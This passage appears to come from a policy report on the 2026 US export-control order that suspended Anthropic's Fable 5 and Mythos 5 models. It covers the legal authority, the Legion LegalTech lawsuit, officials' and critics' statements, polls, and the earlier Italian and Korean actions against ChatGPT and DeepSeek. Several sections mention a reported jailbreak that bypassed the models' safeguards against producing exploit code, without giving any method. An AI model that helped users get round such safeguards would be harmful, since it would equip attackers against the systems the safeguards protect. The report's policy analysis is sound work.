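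Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein thought the department had a framework it could plausibly invoke, but he too considered it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. Both accept that handing over the weights probably would be one.

#### Other powers the department might have used

Restricting services might have avoided the question of what had left the country. BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that a separate section, § 744.6, can cover services even when the regulations do not cover the item involved. At that time, the section applied to providers who knew they were assisting with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which introduced the military-intelligence rules, also imposed licence requirements on "specific activities of U.S. persons".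 Published accounts of Lutnick's letter do not mention such a restriction.

Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law as another alternative. The Treasury Department already prohibits some cloud-based services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, and IEEPA's exception for information would create difficulties for the government.

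### Published information and free speech

The EAR exclude published information and software. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exclusion because so many people could use Fable 5. That argument is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public as a service but did not publish the underlying program, which nobody outside the company could download. It is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

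The Berman Amendment, an exception in IEEPA, bars the President from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817 includes this limit by cross-reference, although the essay describes it as one that the EAR lack. The Secretary may not use that section to control the export of any technology described in the relevant part of IEEPA. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick would lose one of his two legal grounds. Section 744.22 has no such clause in its own text.

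Both exceptions, like the First Amendment, protect people's interest in freely giving and receiving information. That interest is strong when a foreign student asks Fable 5 about French history, and an order covering every question restricts a great deal of such speech to stop a few dangerous answers. The interest is weaker for working attack code, which is a tool as well as a text, so an order aimed only at attack code would have been much easier to defend.

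### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The new bill was still pending there when the controls on Anthropic ended.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a covered item remotely over the internet or a cloud service. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy.

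Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". According to Latham & Watkins, Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" when people train AI models on American chips from abroad. If they were right, Lutnick used a power in June that Congress was still considering granting.

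The debate is useful evidence of what lawmakers believed, but it does not settle what the law means. Members of the 2026 House did not write the 2018 act, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power, not because they are sure it is missing. Representative Gabe Amo described the gap more cautiously, saying that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. Most speakers were also thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, did mention access to tools for offensive cyber operations. He described the bill as aimed at people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text covers any foreign person.

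Even with the bill in force, lawyers could have objected to the June order by disputing whether a running model is an item covered by ECRA. The bill would have required a licence for remote access only to such items.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, the American legal-software company with developers in Canada, took these objections to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said it could never win back the ground competitors would gain during the suspension.

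Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the model's output was informational material.

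For the reasons Harvard Law Review gives, Legion's most promising claim was probably that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under ECRA. The procedural claim was harder to make because ECRA exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also had to challenge an order addressed to Anthropic, which knew the most about the order but was not a party to the lawsuit. When asked about the lawsuit, Anthropic pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

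The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion later dropped the case. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, whether § 4817 required a public process, or whether the free-information exceptions applied. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" goes too far, because Amazon had given officials its findings. But the government had not made its evidence public, and the end of the lawsuit removed the most likely occasion for doing so.

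A short suspension may often escape court review, because the government may restore access before the people harmed have time to find lawyers and prepare a case. The department may have ended the controls only because the safeguards had improved, but it still kept a disputed power that no court had confirmed or rejected.

### Secrecy and the missing hearing

Anthropic had no formal hearing before the order took effect, and the public had no official text. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A government trying to protect the public could have good reasons to do this. A detailed public order might teach attackers how to use the jailbreak, an explanation might expose an intelligence source, and a hearing would take time that officials believed they did not have.

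These reasons are strongest in the first few days. They do not explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no written basis for the restriction, even in a private letter, or why a hearing could not have followed soon after the shutdown. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a federal court held that the government had denied the company due process before the designation. That ruling concerned a different department and statute, so it does not decide whether the export order was lawful, but it shows that invoking national security does not always excuse officials from hearing a company first.

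The missing standard matters more to the consolidation explanation than the missing text does. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how separate enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has openly adopted. Hoefer notes that CAISI can already test what models do, but that the government has not published which test results lead to which restrictions.

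Hoefer contrasts two standards the department might have used. It might restrict a model only for its marginal risk, in which case the finding that cheaper models matched Amazon's results would count heavily against the order. Or it might restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. There is a serious argument for the broader standard, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, because officials need not know what every rival model can do. It would let the government restrict nearly every frontier model. Since Lutnick gave no reasons, developers could not tell which standard they had to meet.

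The department's theory of access could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, any company offering AI over the internet might need licences for foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain its systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. The theory could also be read more narrowly, as a concern only with these models' offensive abilities.

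Officials have not ruled out the broader possibility. Kessler pointed lawmakers to the voluntary system for sharing new models that President Trump created by executive order in June. He warned that if developers stay outside that system, BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely their models spread. A company deciding whether to volunteer must therefore consider that BIS could send it a private letter that takes effect immediately, on a legal theory no judge has examined. This fits the explanation that the government is consolidating its authority, although a regulator who sincerely wanted safer releases might give the same warning.

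None of this shows what officials wanted on 12 June. Congress had given them no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model, so an official who expected an attack that weekend might well have stretched the nearest one, but an official who wanted to punish Anthropic could have sent the same letter. A government victory in court would not have shown that Fable 5 was dangerous either. Under § 744.22, BIS has to find an unacceptable risk that a hostile military intelligence service will obtain or use an item, but not that the item gives that service anything new. A judge could therefore have upheld the order in full even if Kimi K2.7, which anyone in Beijing can download, had found all the same flaws.

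## Stated reasons, objections and public opinion

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named a risk but gave no evidence for it, so officials explained the order afterwards in social-media posts and conversations with reporters, often anonymously. Anthropic responded publicly. Within a week, security professionals, members of Congress and European politicians had also taken positions, and most of these speakers had something to gain or lose.

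### What officials said

David Sacks, the administration's former AI "czar" and by then a leader of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest account in a post on Saturday, 13 June. He wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, he said it bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. He said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Nolan reports that senior White House officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them.

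Sacks's description of the flaw goes beyond the public evidence, which does not show that Amazon's technique gave users the abilities reserved for Mythos 5. He was defending the order a day after Lutnick issued it, and he may have been repeating a colleague's summary. He may also have known of results that remain secret.

His claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw also needs context. Security experts told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that a fix would take weeks of research and that new bypasses might still appear. The controls ended 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Amodei probably could not have fixed the flaw on the afternoon of 12 June. He could withdraw the models or keep them running, and he kept them running. Officials who thought an attack was close had reason to treat that as a refusal, although they reached their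 "last resort" only about a day after Amazon's warning.

In his letter, Lutnick instead cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear is about who obtains a model, so patching one jailbreak would not remove it.

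Semafor reported that a Chinese-linked group was suspected of using Amazon's technique, which would be the best justification for acting so fast. Anthropic replied that it prohibits access from within China, but a determined user can disguise their location. The suspicion is hard to credit because Anthropic says officials never mentioned it to the company, which was keeping its traffic records from launch onwards and could have searched them for the accounts involved. Officials may have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source, but none has made the claim on the record or published evidence for it.

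### Anthropic's reply and Amodei's essay

Anthropic complied with the order, apologised to its customers and called the dispute a misunderstanding. It did not deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not fit that description.

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play down the flaw. The German broadcaster DW said the order could be a major setback to the company's plan to go public later in the year. Anthropic also needed the Commerce Department's cooperation to restore access to its models, which probably explains the mild tone.

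Anthropic had supported giving the government power to block model releases before the dispute began. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models for testing, and officials could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

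Amodei said he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take. A detailed law might therefore have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had become definite enough for binding rules. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to promote it.

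| What Amodei proposed | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Compulsory testing of every model above a threshold of computing power | The order covered two named models from one company |
| A decision that takes account of a qualified third party's assessment | Amazon, an investor and competitor, reported a bypass, and any government assessment is unpublished |
| A blocking power limited to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | The reported concern was cybersecurity |
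| Protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Officials published no standard and held no formal hearing |

The order resembles his proposal only in its subject, cybersecurity. But his list includes no emergency procedure for the days between the discovery of a flaw and the end of the assessment, which is the situation officials thought they were in. It also requires protection against favouritism without describing how this would work.

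Other parts of the essay helped the government's case. Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". An official could have read that on Wednesday and heard on Thursday that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model of the same class. Anthropic answered that those safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to roughly those of models already on sale, but this argument depends on the safeguards working.

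Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thought officials should assess AI models before their release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she pointed out that people inside a company can misuse an unreleased model and that it can leak to adversaries, and she suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Regular assessments would also have given officials a baseline for judging Amazon's report.

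### Whether officials were punishing Anthropic

Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department began over a contract. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to grant the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted that its technology not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that affects whether Pentagon contractors can use a company's products.

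Anthropic sued the government that month. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins, in an interview for the American broadcaster PBS, that the designation had led to multiple lawsuits. The two sides were still litigating in mid-June. One federal court has held that the government denied Anthropic due process before making the designation.

Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with this dispute, but Hegseth made that harder to believe. He wrote on X that his department had already kicked Anthropic "out of our building — forever", and that every passing day proved the decision right. His post shows that a senior official welcomed the company's trouble, but the Commerce Department issued the order, and no published account describes Hegseth as having a part in it. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still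 using Anthropic's most advanced models.

A remark about Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, is more direct evidence of political motives. Axios quoted an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking as saying that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes the suggestion that Anthropic's choice of reviewer inflamed tensions and may have helped bring on the controls. According to the same source, Chris Krebs's support for her analysis did not help. President Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud in 2020.

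The source objected to the reviewer's politics and did not dispute her findings. Officials could reasonably have discounted her because Anthropic had picked her, but her politics are a strange thing to raise with reporters in defence of a purely technical decision. The complaint is, however, a single anonymous remark.

The lack of controls on rival models raised the same suspicion. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level of capability. The official said any model that reached that level would have to go through the administration, which would make sure the government's own security systems were ready. This is a coherent reason to single out Anthropic, because Mythos 5 without safeguards was far better at building exploits than Opus 4.8. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back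 GPT-5.6, which is hard to explain as hostility to Anthropic.

The official's answer has two weaknesses. First, nobody has published the threshold or any test of rival models against it, and Toner told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. Second, Anthropic says officials knew Fable 5's release date and did not object. If any model at Mythos's level needed clearance, they should have asked for it before 9 June.

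Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that the suspension might be "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence does not settle which it was, but it does show that several officials disliked the company. Their dislike is most likely to have affected their decision on 12 June about whether to accept Amodei's word that the bypass was narrow.

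The order may also change how other companies behave. One person familiar with the events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that no company would now defy the White House.

### Amazon's interests and Anthropic's

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, its cloud supplier and a competitor. A deliberately false alarm is unlikely because Amazon, as an investor, stood to lose from anything that lowered Anthropic's value before a share sale. Its other interests may have encouraged it to speak up. When it declined to discuss the warning, Amazon described itself as a cloud provider with many public-sector customers. Such a company wants to stay on good terms with the US government, and it would share the blame if a model it resold helped an attacker.

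Jassy's concerns reportedly extended to frontier models in general, but officials acted against one company. Axios did not name the other firms that contacted officials, so its report does not establish whether Anthropic's direct competitors were among those firms.

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company obtains rules that serve its own interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on 10 June that Amodei's essay would revive such accusations and the charge that he used frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his proposals to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. It treats the proposed power to block models as a restriction on open-source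 competitors.

This argument has some merit, since large developers can most easily afford outside tests. The rule would also be stricter in practice for developers of open-weight models, because officials could stop such a model only before its release. But Amodei's testing requirement applies only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt small developers and presumably cover Anthropic. His proposal would have given officials a clear legal way to withdraw Fable 5.

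By that weekend the two men had largely swapped positions. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, now said its product was too dangerous to leave on sale. Amodei, who had spent the week warning about Mythos-class models, now argued that a flaw in one of them was minor. Neither was necessarily being inconsistent, since someone can doubt predictions of catastrophe and still take a particular bypass seriously. Their general views on AI risk are a poor guide to who was right about the bypass.

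### Security professionals and Congress

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for the security start-up Corridor, organised the open letter against the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes the signatories as a loosely organised group that included security chiefs, researchers and executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Kahn reported about 100 signatories by Monday, 15 June, including people from Nvidia and Google.

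They wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also pointed out that Fable 5's protections were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day. They know the subject well, but they also use such models in their work, so they felt the harm from the suspension directly, while any benefit would have gone mostly to people who never learned they might have been attacked.

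The letter's description of Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and writing exploits is in tension with its complaint that defenders have lost the best models. If other models were about as good, attackers gained little from the bypass, but defenders could also have switched to those models. The bypass was more worrying if Fable 5 was much better. The letter's two claims could both be true if Fable 5 was better at large defensive projects but no better at the simple tasks in Amazon's report. That is plausible, but few of the signatories can have tested it in the three days the model was on sale.

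Most of the first reactions in Congress were cautious. Senator Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, told CyberScoop that he wanted to see the basis for the administration's order and was "a little skeptical because of their otherwise announced antipathy to this company" (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, 2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that political appointees were making decisions that belonged to experts, and that companies had to guess how to comply.

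Democrats had a partisan reason to criticise the administration, so the Republican responses are more informative. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, agreed that advanced hacking ability was a national security matter, but warned against putting American companies, allies and defenders of infrastructure at a disadvantage. Four days after the order, Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, said nobody had briefed him on the reasoning and withheld judgement.

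On 18 June, four House members wrote to Lutnick. Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) names them as the Democrats Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. The letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, takes no position on whether the order was right. It puts 12 questions to the department, including these:

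- Was the worrying ability unique to one developer or model, and had the department tested every model against the same standard?
- What technical evaluations supported the decision, and who took part in them?
- When did officials first raise their concerns with Anthropic, and did they give it the facts and a chance to fix the problem?
- Who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria?
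- Did the department intend to send similar letters to other developers?

Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, highlighted the last of these questions, whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. The members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified session. That offer weakens the argument that secrecy prevented officials from explaining themselves, because they could have shown Congress their evidence without publishing it.

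### Dependence on American models

European politicians focused more on how quickly Washington could cut off their access than on the jailbreak. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". Both argued for sovereign AI, the idea that a country should control the models and computing equipment it relies on.

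In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons" and criticised British policy for putting safety ahead of building the country's own AI capacity.

These politicians had causes to promote, and no hospital could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. Still, their statements are evidence that American allies now have a reason to buy or build something else, a harm that counting only lost working hours would miss. The statements don't help establish whether the bypass was dangerous. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, called the order "another step on the balkanization of technology" and warned that AI companies might become less open with the US government about future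 models.

The order had a more immediate effect on safety work. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter article by thezvi, points out that it shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had come closer than any other tester to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The government had therefore cut off the people best placed to say how serious the problem was. Toner thought export control was very poorly suited to the purpose, because it kept the models from allied governments just when they needed them for cyber defence. The European Commission said the models offered significant benefits, including for cyber defence, but also raised serious security concerns.

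### What the polls asked

Polls can measure whether people accept a government's power to make decisions like this one, and so whether that power would have public legitimacy. Respondents had no more evidence than anyone else about whether the June order prevented any attacks, so their answers cannot show whether it did.

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, during the suspension, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included three questions about who should control AI safety.

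| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough with the situation 56% |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |

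The first question concerned the Anthropic dispute, and the largest group of respondents did not know enough to answer it. Only about half had heard of Claude. Those who chose a side preferred the government by about two to one. In Verasight's breakdown by party, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38 percent to 9, and Democrats also trusted the government more. But Verasight did not ask whether the suspension was justified. Someone could trust the government more in general and still think Lutnick had made a mistake.

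The 81 percent figure is limited evidence of support for the June suspension because of how the question was worded. The question treated the risk as established, whereas in June it was disputed. It also mentioned no downside for users, and it was about blocking a release, whereas millions of people already had access to Fable 5. Even so, support was almost equal among Democrats (83 percent) and Republicans (80 percent), which suggests that the power to block releases would have broad legitimacy. A larger share, 89 percent, wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

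Many respondents shared Sacks's suspicion of the industry. When asked about the regulations that AI companies propose, 43 percent said the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves, and 9 percent said they mainly wanted to protect the public. Another 15 percent said the companies wanted both equally, and the rest were not sure.

Public opinion had leaned towards Anthropic in its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, published a poll of 1,976 adults questioned on 25 February. Forty-seven percent called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29 percent said it was necessary for national security. Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, by 45 percent to 35. In a Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March, nearly half sided with Anthropic rather than Hegseth.

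Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, polled 1,251 likely voters online between 6 and 8 March. Two-thirds said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data. These results are compatible with Verasight's, since people may want the government to restrain a dangerous product and also want companies to resist when the government is the customer. Anyone citing public opinion on "the Anthropic dispute" therefore has to say which dispute they mean.

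General support for controlling AI also reflects worries that have little to do with hacking. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Withdrawing one model for 18 days does little to address fears of job loss.

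Trust in the people who would use the power is much weaker. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Four months after his administration forced a leading company to shut down its newest models, one Utah teacher complained that it would let companies "do whatever they want". In a *Fox News Poll* of 1,001 registered voters interviewed between 12 and 15 December 2025, about a quarter each chose the technology industry, state governments and Congress to oversee AI, while 11 percent chose the president (Balara, 2025). Verasight respondents who said "the government" should have the final say may therefore have meant Congress or an expert agency. The June decision, however, came from Lutnick and White House officials, and Sy and Hudgins reported that the president had agreed to it.

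## Restrictions in other countries: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Before June 2026, governments in Europe and Asia had cut off some or all users' access to three other chatbots. Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023, and Italy and South Korea restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. Officials were worried about personal data or sexual images, and did not argue that the models were too capable to leave on the market.

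### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Its president signed an emergency order against OpenAI on 30 March.

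The order applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people. Article 58 lets a national authority make a company stop using such information, temporarily or permanently. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't serve users without handling data about them, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to Italy because this order, unlike the June 2026 one, depended on people's location, not their citizenship.

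Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four faults that the Garante found. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's own terms required users to be at least 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply.

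These faults were not new in late March, so it is unclear why they had become an emergency. Carlo Blengino raised this point on 2 April on a mailing list hosted by Nexa (2023), a research centre in Turin. He objected that the Garante's president had signed the order alone, saying there was no time to convene the board, but had not explained the urgency. On 4 April, after the order had taken effect, the Garante sent OpenAI its first written questions about how ChatGPT worked. The board ratified the order on 8 April.

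The two sides then moved quickly. OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April, the Garante published nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show users a link to it when they signed up or returned;
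- let people object to this use of their data, and have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- ask all users in Italy their age.

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May and to submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

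OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks. Orlando (2023) records that the Garante welcomed the "steps forward" that day but continued its investigation. The new age check relied on whatever date of birth a user entered, and OpenAI said it was still studying how to correct false statements. None of the nine conditions dealt with the bug that had started the investigation.

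The best argument that the order protected the public is that it changed the product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age check, all added within weeks to a service used by hundreds of millions of people. The article argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. The order probably did speed them up, but OpenAI might have made them without a shutdown, in response to the investigations that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened around the same time.

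The publicity campaign could support the view that the order was a bid for authority, because the Garante wanted to approve the campaign's content, which goes well beyond repairing a service. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it, and in June it was still dissatisfied with the company's plans. But the campaign also had a protective purpose, since people who had never used ChatGPT could hardly exercise a right to remove their data if they hadn't heard of it.

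### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had failed to notify it of the 2023 data breach, had trained models without first identifying a legal basis, and had inadequate transparency and age checks. The fine also covered the company's unsatisfactory publicity campaign, and the Garante ordered another one lasting six months.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the Garante's decision on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Garante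 opened its formal case but before it imposed the fine. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

The Garante had anticipated this objection. It had sent Ireland its evidence on ongoing violations but kept the cases on those it considered finished, reasoning that OpenAI had no Irish establishment when they took place. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction and relied on a 2019 opinion from the EU's board of data-protection authorities, under which pending cases should move when a company sets up in Europe. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and so did not need to consider the other nine.

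The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law on training data or whether the fine was too high. It also did not review the 2023 shutdown. The court noted that the GDPR lets any affected national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another country leads the case. Italian regulators could still use that exception to stop a chatbot in an emergency, so the ruling limits their power to punish a company more than their power to cut off a service.

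*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that the judgment may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The scholars doubt that the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, though the judge evidently expected that regulator to take over the whole case. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

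After the judgment, Garante Privacy removed the text of the fine from its website and described the removal as temporary. By March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The shutdown quickly changed OpenAI's conduct, but three years later it was still unclear how much of what the company had originally done was unlawful.

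### Two responses to DeepSeek

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, while its app was climbing the download charts. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in.

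The Garante issued an order the same day. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the faults: DeepSeek had not properly answered the Garante's questions, its privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, it stored data in China without the required security safeguards, and it had no representative in the EU. The Garante used the same article of the GDPR as it had against OpenAI, but this time it made the limitation "definitive", even though its investigation was unfinished. The order took effect on receipt. The Garante told DeepSeek how to appeal but set no conditions for a return, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

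South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025 and began analysing the app. DeepSeek named a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February. According to the commission, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company acknowledged that its attention to Korean privacy law had been "somewhat lacking". The commission expected fixes to take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service meanwhile. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 pm on 15 February. According to The Korea Times (2025), the commission thought this was the first time the company had voluntarily suspended its service anywhere. The Chinese government urged other countries not to politicise technology.

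The commission gave its reasons at a press briefing two days later. It had confirmed that user data was going to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and that DeepSeek was collecting too much personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. In April the commission announced that between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without proper consent. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that 1.5 million Koreans may have been affected.

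The commission told DeepSeek to find a lawful basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already passed on. The company had added age checks and fixed security flaws during the inspection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek had accepted only part of the commission's recommendations by then.

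The Korean suspension was less strict than the Italian ban and led to more visible fixes, but it protected people less while it lasted. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. An official said that blocking existing users was not easy because of the nature of the internet. The risk to personal information had prompted the suspension, but the commission could only advise these users not to type such information into the chatbot.

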